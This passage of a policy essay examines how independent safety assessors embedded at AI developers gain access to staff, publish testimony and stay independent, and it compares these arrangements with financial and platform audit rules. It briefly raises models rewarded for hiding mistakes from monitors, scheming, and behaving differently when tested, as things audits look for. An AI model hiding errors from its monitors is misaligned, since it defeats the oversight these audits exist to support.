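| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | About 11 weeks | Researchers; selection and channel unclear | METR reported average estimates from polls and interviews | Anthropic: any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so |
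| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Four months | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names; others only after Apollo involves OpenAI | Only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | OpenAI: confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |
| METR at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Unclear; covers one training run | OpenAI's description of METR's access lists data and no staff | Unclear | OpenAI: confidential information |
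| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | Researchers who can provide context, with OpenAI's prior approval | No specific term announced; nothing on internal-only models | OpenAI: intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may say if this meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its work | Unclear; Goodfire will publish some findings | OpenAI: confidential information |

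Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors "seem to really be allowed to talk to employees". This fits the passages thezvi quotes from OpenAI's post, in which OpenAI promised Apollo and Transluce "researchers who can provide context" but listed model checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records for METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a more general statement from OpenAI that assessors would have discussions with the responsible researchers and engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR may still be able to arrange conversations, and it would be odd if it couldn't, since it probably has the most experience of the four in interviewing AI developers' staff.

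The financial terms also vary. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire, while METR and Transluce take no fee but may accept computing credits. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Because Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, thezvi regards the arrangement as closer to contract work than to an audit. That seems fair, and it would make Goodfire's conversations with staff a poor model for audit interviews, however frank they are.

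OpenAI also has some say over who asks the questions. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, treats this approval power and OpenAI's choice of interviewees as signs that the assessments aren't truly independent. Some screening is hard to object to when people will be handling unreleased models, but a company could use it to keep out an interviewer known for persistence. An auditor could guard against this by publishing how many people the company turned down and on which of the permitted grounds.

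### How far the terms fall short

Transluce states in its announcement that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. According to Von Arx, no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Slack would be valuable to an auditor interested in testimony mainly because it holds what people wrote before they knew an auditor would ask. An engineer's message from the week of a failed test is a separate account of that test, whereas her answer three months later may have been influenced by the official version.

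OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to talk to employees beyond those already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. These statements could both be true even if the September promise has not been met. OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. It did not mention Altman's pledge, according to thezvi, who hopes the pilots will lead to fuller access.

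None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. This also limits the value of interviews, because staff testimony would add most on questions of compliance. Transluce and OpenAI intend to conduct a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include how test results inform decisions to release a model. An auditor could hardly study that well without talking to the people who make those decisions.

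By December, Apollo and OpenAI apparently disagreed openly about the terms. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to answer its main questions. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI took the work to cover only "one part of one model's training." The article is a brief secondary report and doesn't make clear whether OpenAI changed the agreement or read it more narrowly than Apollo did. If Meinke is right, probably fewer employees have knowledge relevant to the pilot, which would make it easier to trace a remark to the person who made it.

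### Whom Apollo may talk to

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak with. Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This is useful when Apollo can identify the right person, for example from an engineer's name on a piece of training code. It is less useful for finding someone who argued against a decision in a meeting and left no record of it.

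Employees who are not on the list can still approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. If a researcher believes that her manager described a test result too favourably, for example, she cannot discuss it in any depth with Apollo without OpenAI learning that she wants to talk. An employee who wants to contradict her manager may mind this far more than one with something trivial to report, so the rule could deter some of the most useful witnesses even if OpenAI never refuses a request.

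A year earlier, METR had better terms at Anthropic in this respect. It could contact employees privately, so an employee could in principle have spoken to METR without a manager knowing.

Infobae also reports that Apollo must send any follow-up about confidential information through the company, which further weakens the separation between interviewees. If the second interviewee mentions an abandoned experiment and Apollo asks OpenAI about it, people at OpenAI learn what Apollo is interested in before it meets the third. Without intending to coach anyone, a manager trying to help might ask the team to look up the facts, and the team would then arrive with one shared version. Apollo could limit this by finishing its first interviews on a topic before sending follow-up questions.

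### When an employee contradicts the company

Apollo needs an attestation or independent proof before it publishes what staff say. This rule matters little unless an employee says something OpenAI would rather not hear.

One claim Apollo is assessing is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls. An engineer on the approved list might tell Apollo that one stage of training did reward a model for hiding its mistakes from its monitors. OpenAI might then investigate, find that she is right and attest to it, much as Anthropic did in 2025 when it corrected its answer to METR about training pressure. Apollo could then publish the fact she had raised.

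If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for other evidence. According to UA.News, OpenAI is to provide relevant code and datasets, the results of training runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate versions of models. If the reward appears in this material, Apollo no longer needs the engineer to confirm it. But Apollo's access covers only agreed models, periods and claims, so it could be unable to examine a training stage just outside the agreed period. OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility.

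Apollo might therefore find no evidence for or against what the engineer said. In that case, it can't publish the engineer's account and can only report that OpenAI refused to attest. How much readers can learn from that refusal depends on exactly what Apollo asked OpenAI to attest to.

Suppose Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to the engineer's claim that the training stage rewarded hiding mistakes. If she is wrong, an honest company has to decline. Say Apollo thinks she is 60 per cent likely to be right, and OpenAI would decline half the time if she were. In 100 such cases, OpenAI would decline 30 of the 60 in which she is right and all 40 in which she is wrong. After a refusal, the probability that she is right falls to 30/70, or about 43 per cent, although a suspicious reader would probably take the refusal as a sign of guilt.

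Now suppose that Apollo asks for the opposite attestation, that no stage of training rewarded hiding mistakes. An honest company can sign this only if the engineer is wrong. Let's say, using invented numbers, that it declines in 54 of the 60 cases in which she is right and, out of caution, in 8 of the 40 in which she is wrong. After a refusal, the probability that she is right is 54/62, or about 87 per cent. This is the opposite of the earlier result, although the engineer and the reluctance to speak are the same. A refusal will make it more likely that she is right whenever the company is less willing to sign a false statement than a true one.

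An auditor would therefore benefit from asking the company to attest to its own favourable claims, if the agreement lets the auditor choose the wording. The auditor would also need to be able to publish any claim the company refused to sign, because "OpenAI declined one attestation about training" is nearly useless to a reader. If a company declined nearly every request as a matter of policy, readers would learn almost nothing from its refusals, however Apollo worded the requests.

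A request for attestation may also expose the source, especially in a small team. Auditors can reduce this risk by sending a long standard set of requests before the first interview, much as METR did with its assurance checklist, and including many matters that nobody has raised. This works best when the auditor can foresee the topic. It doesn't protect a source who reveals something unexpected, and finding out unexpected things is a large part of the reason to interview staff.

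There is a decent case for the restriction. Employees get things wrong, and publishing an offhand remark as a finding would be unfair to the company. Staff may also talk more freely if they know their remarks won't be published unconfirmed. Journalists offer sources similar terms for similar reasons. But a journalist's source is usually hiding from her employer as well as from the public, and Apollo's terms do much less to hide staff from their employer.

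Testimony that assessors can't publish might still reach OpenAI's board. The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these matters for the OpenAI Foundation's board, will have access to full reports and can speak directly with the assessors, according to Infobae. Transluce can also take concerns to the committee itself. If the agreements permit it, an assessor could use these conversations to pass on a worrying but unconfirmed account without naming anyone. Any effect would depend on how willing the committee is to press management.

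### The three dismissals

In early October 2026, between the September pledges and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential company information with an outside AI safety organisation, citing people familiar with the matter.

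OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broke the trust essential to its work. It said their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It later referred to another breach of trust that the researchers had left out of their statements. An OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations in a letter from the three.

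The researchers believe OpenAI dismissed them for safety advocacy and that its stated reasons were a pretext. In their letter to board members and safety committees, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and support open dialogue between its safety researchers and outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are."

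Contact with outside evaluators was part of the job for at least one of them. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical point of contact for two of the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Boise State Public Radio, and thezvi describes all three as closely involved with METR's report on it. So talking to METR can't by itself have been a breach in Korbak's case. But a company may authorise a contact person to share only some things, and a person can break a disclosure rule while sincerely trying to help an investigation. A company can also enforce a real rule selectively against people it finds troublesome, so the two accounts could each be partly right.

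The three had all publicly criticised the pace or safety of AI development. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy that he was allowed to say so. This is weak evidence both that the company tolerated dissent and that it had a motive for dismissing him.

Outsiders still don't know what information the three shared, with whom, or whether the recipient already had a right to see it under a confidentiality agreement. They also don't know what the additional breach was, whether OpenAI told the three about it, how clear the procedures were at the time, or whether other employees had done the same without consequences. According to thezvi, most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of the company's record. That record is a reason to want more evidence, but it doesn't establish what happened here.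 OpenAI may also have legal and ethical reasons not to publish details about former employees. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded more generally that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

Critics claim that the dismissals will make employees withhold things they would otherwise have told auditors. This is plausible whoever is right about the dismissals, because employees respond to what they think happened, and an unexplained dismissal leaves them to guess which conversations are safe. The direct evidence is thin. It consists mainly of Balesni's account of frightened former colleagues and of warnings from other former employees, such as Pamela Mishkin, who told people at AI labs that their employers could dismiss them at any moment. These people know the company, but several have a grievance against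 it, and none of them has measured the effect on what employees tell auditors.

Auditors could collect better evidence with fairly little effort by publishing how many employees they invited to talk, how many declined, and how many approached them unasked. A fall in these numbers after October would support the claim, though OpenAI's approved list would now lower them too. Clear written rules might also reverse part of any effect, since an employee who knows what she may say has less reason to stay silent.

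### Controlled channels or free conversation

AI companies worry that evaluators working inside them could take proprietary information to rivals, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. The worry is reasonable because METR has worked with four competing developers within a year, and a researcher who learns at one company why a training method failed will still know it when she visits the next. She might reveal it unintentionally by asking an unusually well-informed question. A company can keep a document on a locked device, but it has no comparable control over what someone remembers from a conversation. Giving an outsider access to all of a company's Slack messages would also expose customers' information and the private affairs of employees who never agreed to take part in an audit.

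*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay clearly makes sense for a flaw in a monitoring system, which attackers could exploit. It is harder to justify for testimony. If an engineer says that her team skipped a safety review, publishing this promptly does little to help an attacker, while a delay gives her employer time to work out who said it.

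The main argument for free conversation is that auditors don't know what to ask for. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots", and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned from a researcher's remark that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate. An auditor confined to a list drawn up in advance will mostly hear about matters the company already considered relevant. Korbak argued after the November announcement that embedded auditing will achieve its aims only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job." Balesni recalled that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left OpenAI, and that he had asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate, given Altman's promise.

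Much of this disagreement is about whether a company can protect its secrets without knowing which employees talk to auditors. The company already controls what information leaves its premises. It can issue the devices, vet the auditors, bind them to confidentiality, impose cooling-off periods before they work for a rival, and redact the report. None of these measures requires a list of approved interviewees. Such a list does have some use, since it limits how many secrets an auditor learns. But the approved engineers on a training team probably know more commercially valuable information than a colleague in another department who wants to report that someone ignored a warning.

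As a compromise, OpenAI's board committee, rather than its management, might clear contacts with staff outside the list. The auditor would tell the committee who wanted to talk and about what, and management would learn only that a conversation on some topic had taken place. If a leak followed, the committee would have a record of these contacts. The company would lose little secrecy, and the change would deal with the worst feature of the present rule, as long as employees trusted the committee to keep their names from management.

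### Months in the same building

Embedded auditors can also talk to people many times outside formal interviews, which should make coaching harder. An employee can repeat an agreed account for an hour, but it is much more difficult to keep it up through four months of chance remarks and questions about details that nobody thought to prepare. The auditor also learns the local jargon and notices when a familiar colleague suddenly sounds scripted. Staff can see what happens to people who talk to the auditor, and others may follow if nothing bad happens to the first few.

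Working alongside a team can make an auditor less impartial. An auditor who has eaten lunch with a team since November may not want to write in February that the team was careless. She may come to see its habits as normal, or accept an explanation because she likes the person who gave it. Some of this familiarity can predate the audit. Apollo Research had already worked with OpenAI on stress-testing its methods against scheming, on how models behave when they know someone is testing them, and on how their preferences shift during training. That experience helps Apollo's team know what to ask and whom to suggest for the list, but it also means the team is partly assessing colleagues and work it helped develop.

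A long stay also gives staff more time to tell each other what the auditor has asked. Over four months, the whole team is likely to learn what interests the auditor, and its members may come to describe events the same way without anyone deciding to.

Which effect is larger probably depends on how freely people can talk, and the AI cases so far can't show which it is. The summer pilot lasted three weeks. Apollo has four months, but it has to reach staff through OpenAI's list, so it risks growing close to a small approved group without hearing much from anyone else. It could limit this by interviewing each of them alone in the first week or two, before friendships form and staff tell each other the questions, and keeping the notes to compare with what they say later. It could also have a colleague who has never worked on site conduct the interviews that its most critical findings depend on.

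## Rules on the auditor's independence from the developer

Financial auditors have long spent months working beside clients they liked and hoped to keep. Their professional standards distinguish between independence of mind and independence in appearance. The International Monetary Fund's Independent Evaluation Office quotes definitions of both. An auditor has independence of mind if no influence compromises their professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would lead "a reasonable and informed third party" to conclude that something had compromised the auditor's judgement.

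The appearance of independence matters a lot when the evidence comes from interviews. Somebody with the data can redo a biased analysis of test results, but an interviewer who decides not to press an engineer on an awkward answer leaves almost no trace. Readers can't know the interviewer's motives and seldom see the notes, so they have to judge the auditor largely by its ties to the developer.

### Threats and the rules that answer them

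The international code of ethics for accountants lists self-interest, self-review, familiarity and intimidation among the threats to an auditor's independence. AI auditors face another threat because they need access to do their work, and the developer can usually refuse it next time.

| Threat | How it could affect an AI auditor | Usual countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Bad news could cost the auditor fees or other business | Bans on shareholdings, business ties and fees that depend on the result |
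| Self-review | The auditor assesses a test or safeguard that it helped to build | Bans on selling the client certain other services |
| Familiarity | The interviewer has worked with the team for years, or hopes to join it | Rotation of staff; cooling-off periods between jobs |
| Intimidation | The developer threatens to sue, dismiss or publicly attack the auditor | Appointment by a board committee; laws against coercing auditors |
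| Dependence on continued access | The developer may not invite a critical auditor back | No established rule |

Financial auditors need access too, but the law requires listed companies to have an audit, so a company that drops one auditor must find another. A listed US company must tell investors within four business days that it has changed auditors. It must also report any significant disagreements with the former auditor and ask that auditor to state publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. An AI developer that stops inviting an evaluator usually doesn't have to explain why to anyone. A disclosure rule like the American one would cost very little and would make it harder for developers to quietly drop a critical evaluator.

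### Limits in US financial audits

The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 did much to shape the current American rules. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and about $27 million from other services to Enron. Andersen therefore risked losing more than the audit fee if it upset Enron. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then tightened its independence rule, Rule 2-01.

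Under the rule's general test, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would doubt its capacity for objective and impartial judgement. An auditor can therefore comply with every specific limit and still fail. The main specific limits are:

- The audit firm may not invest in the client or have a direct business relationship with it, except as an ordinary customer. Material indirect relationships are out too.
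- Its fee may not depend on its findings.
- It may not sell the client certain services, including bookkeeping, valuations, outsourced internal audit, legal services and the design of financial information systems. The client's audit committee must approve any permitted services in advance.
- The lead partner and the partner who reviews the work must leave the engagement after five years and stay away for five. Other senior audit partners must leave after seven years and stay away for two.
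- The firm loses its independence if the client gives a member of the audit team a senior role in financial reporting within a year.

The client still pays the auditor, but under Sarbanes-Oxley a committee of independent directors chooses the auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work, so the executives whose accounts are being audited don't formally control the appointment. SEC rules also prohibit officers and directors from misleading or coercing the auditor. An executive who lies to the auditor in an interview is therefore breaking the law, so this prohibition protects interviews more directly than the limits on fees do.

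Rotation applies to partners but not to their firm, which may keep the same client for decades. A new partner brings a new perspective but still works for a firm that wants to keep the client. Rotation would also have a drawback in an AI audit, because interviewers need time to learn the developer's jargon and may be most useful shortly before they have to leave.

### Platform audits in the European Union

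Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act is a closer model for AI, because it covers technology companies and concerns risks to the public. Very large online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They choose the auditor, subject to conditions in the law.

The auditor must not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit not to sell any in the 12 months after it. An auditor may not do these audits for the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result. It must also have no other conflicts of interest.

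These limits are looser than the American ones in some ways. An auditor may sell the platform unrelated services throughout the audit, as long as this doesn't create a conflict of interest. But the ten-year limit applies to the whole auditing organisation, while the SEC's rotation rule applies only to individual partners.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to give its auditor access to relevant data and premises and to answer the auditor's oral or written questions. It doesn't specify which employee answers or who else is in the room, so a platform could presumably send a compliance manager to answer everything. But the platform may not hamper or unduly influence the audit, and if the auditor can't examine something, the audit report must explain why. The platform may remove confidential information from the public version, but regulators get the full report.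 When OpenAI or Anthropic redacts an evaluator's report, generally no regulator automatically sees what was removed.

Applying the 12-month limit to AI would raise awkward questions about some current auditors. For example, Apollo Research previously worked with OpenAI on scheming, and one would need to know when that work ended and whether it was a service to OpenAI or joint research.

### Standards and codes for AI

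The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys plans from states, Congress, the executive branch and industry. Most existing rules are voluntary or leave the auditor's independence largely up to the developer and the auditor.

ISO/IEC 42006 is an international standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, the policies and processes by which an organisation governs its AI. It builds on an older standard for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bars them from advising clients on setting up their management systems. A certifier that has done a client's internal audits must wait two years before certifying that client. The client chooses and pays the certifier, which the older standard treats as a potential threat to impartiality. The client must also arrange access to relevant personnel. These rules are reasonable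 for a routine certificate, but a certificate shows that a company has a working process for managing AI, not that a particular claim about a model is true.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of outside evaluators, has written AEF-1, a standard specifically for evaluations. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency, but applies only where evaluators and developers agree to use it. Because evaluators wrote it, the standard probably reflects what they find hardest about the work, and it may be less strict about ties to developers that many of them have.

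Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it helps companies meet are binding. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to running their own tests. The developers choose the evaluators. They can skip external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. The code sets no cooling-off period like the SEC's, and it covers evaluators' access to models and information but not private interviews.

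The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is even vaguer. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The one-page document is voluntary and, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, does not set out how the reviews should proceed. A company could therefore claim to be keeping the pledge even if it hired a business partner as its auditor and forbade it to speak to any employee.

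### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

State law has so far relied more on disclosure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to report the extent to which they used third-party evaluators, but does not require them to hire any. Two other California bills went further in their 2025 drafts. Under SB 813, the state would designate private bodies to certify AI developers and could withdraw the designation from a body that lost its independence from the industry. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

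The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte (R-California) introduced on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) and other cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that vary with the developer's size and include independent audits. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

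Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this model, says the government would license competing verification organisations and could revoke a verifier's licence if its work did not hold up in practice. Fathom doesn't say in its announcement who would pay the verifiers or whether they could interview staff. If developers could choose their verifier, competition might reward leniency, since a company would probably prefer the verifier least likely to cause trouble. Revocation is meant to counter that, and it should work reasonably well for failures that show up quickly. But the bill is concerned with catastrophic risks, and a lax verifier could keep its licence for years because no catastrophe had happened yet.

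The bill has not become law, and its prospects are uncertain. In mid-September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress might combine the bill with other AI bills for a floor vote in December. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what they would do about AI. Because Trahan supports the bill, it could plausibly return in a new form.

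Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (SB 315). If a weak federal audit rule displaced stronger state ones, auditors could have less protection than before.

### What Brundage and colleagues and the open letter propose

Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods and disclosure of financial ties. They also propose standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor. OpenAI's November agreements, which set different terms for each assessor, show why this might help. When a company can negotiate with each assessor separately, an assessor that asks for unrestricted interviews may lose the work to one that doesn't.

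Somebody would have to enforce these safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that inspects US audit firms. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, convening the founding members. This would stop a single developer from punishing its auditor by cutting the fee. It would do less to counter interests that all developers share, such as avoiding strict regulation, especially if their own association ran the fund. The Federation of American Scientists'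 *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat provides some evidence that changing who pays auditors can change what they report.

Evaluators have published their own conditions for independence. On 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for evaluators inside AI companies to be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports the letter's minimum conditions. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, and the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them and accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings. Reuters reports that the signatories, who numbered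 more than 200 by October, also want evaluators to control their findings, have broad access to the companies and be protected from retaliation.

The table compares the main rules and proposals.

| Rule or proposal | Is it binding? | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Ties it restricts | Access to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US financial audit rules | Yes, for listed companies | Board committee chooses; company pays | Investments, business relationships, contingent fees, many other services; rotation and cooling-off | Executives may not mislead the auditor |
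| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Yes, for very large platforms | Platform chooses and pays | Related services for 12 months either side; contingent fees; more than ten years' service | Platform must answer questions; silent on who answers |
| ISO/IEC 42006 with 17021-1 | No | Client chooses and pays | Consultancy; two-year gap after internal audits | Client arranges access to relevant personnel |
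| EU code of practice | Signing is voluntary; the AI Act binds | Developer chooses; no set payment model | Evaluators must be independent; no fixed cooling-off period | No specific right to private interviews |
| White House accord | No | Silent | Silent, beyond the word "independent" | Silent |
| FRONTIER Act | No, still a bill | Government licenses competing verifiers; payment unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
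| Brundage and colleagues | No | Seek alternatives to payment by the developer | Disclosure of financial ties; cooling-off in both directions | Interviews, in proportion to the level of assurance |
| Open letter | No | Payment may not depend on findings | Ownership, governance and other significant business | Broad access to the companies |

### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced Accenture's appointment on the day the open letter came out. The work, led by Accenture's AI business Faculty, includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. This scope is promising and broader than that of any of OpenAI's November agreements. But a commercial tie could do real damage in this work, because the evaluator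 may have to report that its business partner broke a commitment.

The tie is substantial. When Anthropic (2025) announced the joint business group nine months earlier, it said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. The companies also agreed to invest together in a centre inside Accenture that designs new products for Accenture's clients. If Faculty found a serious flaw in Claude, it would be reporting on a product that thousands of its Accenture colleagues were helping to sell.

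Accenture would almost certainly fail the American test, which bars direct business relationships whether or not they influence anyone. In a fairly close precedent from 2004, an SEC administrative judge barred the accounting firm Ernst & Young from taking on new listed audit clients for six months, because it had audited the software company PeopleSoft while running a business with it based on PeopleSoft's products. The European rule for platforms is less clear-cut, because selling Claude to other companies isn't obviously a service to Anthropic related to the safety of its models. The decision would therefore depend on the general ban on conflicts of interest. Accenture also doesn't meet the open letter's condition on other commercial business, as Tom's Guide pointed out, although no AI company owns it and there is no sign that its fee depends on what it finds.

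The audit fee is probably less of a worry than the partnership around Claude, which could grow to be worth far more to Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's reported annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose that, but Faculty, a much smaller business within the group, might find it harder.

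There is a reasonable case for appointing Accenture. Anthropic argues that the work is urgent and that no settled system for funding it exists. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run and plans to add other evaluators, some of which would use their own money. Accenture can also hire at a scale that no nonprofit can match, and it has a large reputation to protect, though Arthur Andersen's large reputation did not prevent its audit failures. Accenture isn't tied to Anthropic alone, since it had announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), but this also means there are two developers it would rather not upset.

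Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. Reuters doesn't report which group Faculty belongs to. If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic could approve the reports of an evaluator that it also pays and does business with, and readers would have very little reason to treat a favourable report as independent. Anthropic could fix much of this without dropping Accenture by giving up its right to approve reports and having another organisation interview staff about whether Anthropic keeps its commitments.

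### METR and unpaid access

METR does much better under the usual rules. According to AFP, it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. In August 2026, METR announced that it had secured commitments of around $71 million in six months. It used about $400,000 of OpenAI credits for its Hugging Face investigation, less than 0.6 per cent of that sum, so it could have bought the computing power itself. Credits matter more for a small evaluator without such donors, and paying for them out of a grant would remove the question about independence at modest cost.

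David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Rules about payment by the developer don't fully address this concern, because if a donor to METR held a large stake in Anthropic, the donor could gain from a favourable report even though Anthropic had paid nothing. The SEC's rule also covers the finances of the people who do the audit and their immediate families, and METR could publish comparable information about its assessors and large donors. Such ties don't show that they influenced METR's work, and METR's repeated public disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that they didn't.

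METR depends on developers mainly for access, and the usual independence rules barely address this. The open letter's ban on rewards that depend on findings could in principle cover access, since a developer might invite back only the evaluators whose reports it likes. But no one needs to write that condition into a contract. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR's own admissions about its August report support her claim.

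Developers can also influence an unpaid auditor's text directly. According to Tom's Guide, METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version. METR's disclosure of this helps, as does its final say over the text.

A rule could protect the auditor's independence by guaranteeing access for a fixed term, say two years, and barring the developer from ending it because of an unwelcome finding. The developer could still remove an individual who leaked secrets, but would have to give its reasons to an outside body. Near the end of the term the auditor would worry about renewal, as financial auditors do, so a single long term without renewal might work better. Anthropic is giving a METR team employee-like access, and that arrangement would be a good place to try such a rule.

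### Strict rules and a small pool of experts

The strongest practical objection to strict rules is that few people can do this work. An interviewer who doesn't understand how companies train models may accept an evasive answer about training because it sounds technical, and most people who do understand it work for a developer or recently left one. The EU code allows for this shortage by exempting developers who can't find a suitable evaluator. AFP reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Strict rules could have that result if only a few organisations met them.

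The objection is stronger against some rules than others. Banning evaluators that have large commercial partnerships with developers would mostly exclude big consulting firms, whose specialists could move to an evaluator without such ties. A long cooling-off period for everyone who has worked at any developer would exclude many of the best interviewers, and there is no quick way to replace them.

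If cooling-off periods applied only to audits of a person's former employer, most people who recently left a developer would remain eligible for any given audit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 people could competently interview a developer's training staff, and that 24 of them left one of four developers in the past two years, six from each. A two-year ban on auditing any developer would leave 36 people for each audit, while a ban on auditing only their former employer would leave 54. Developers may object to being questioned by someone who recently worked for a rival, but confidentiality agreements can partly address that concern.

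Developers and evaluators have considered preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, a person familiar with the talks told Reuters. This would protect trade secrets, but it would worsen the shortage of experts and might leave a small evaluator dependent on a single developer. Applying the rule to individuals rather than whole organisations would cause less harm. METR could then keep separate teams at Anthropic and OpenAI, and losing one client would not end its work.

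The SEC exempts small audit firms, those with fewer than five listed clients and fewer than ten partners, from partner rotation, provided that the oversight board reviews each of those audits at least every three years. An AI regulator could let a small evaluator keep an expert with a past tie to the developer, as long as the evaluator disclosed the tie and outsiders checked its work more often. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia to gather enough expertise. For interviews, a specialist with ties to the developer could help draft the technical questions, while someone without ties chose the witnesses, asked the questions and decided what went into the report. The specialist might also need to read the answers, since the interviewer could miss an evasive one, but would not have to attend the interviews.

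## Rules on interviewing staff privately and apart

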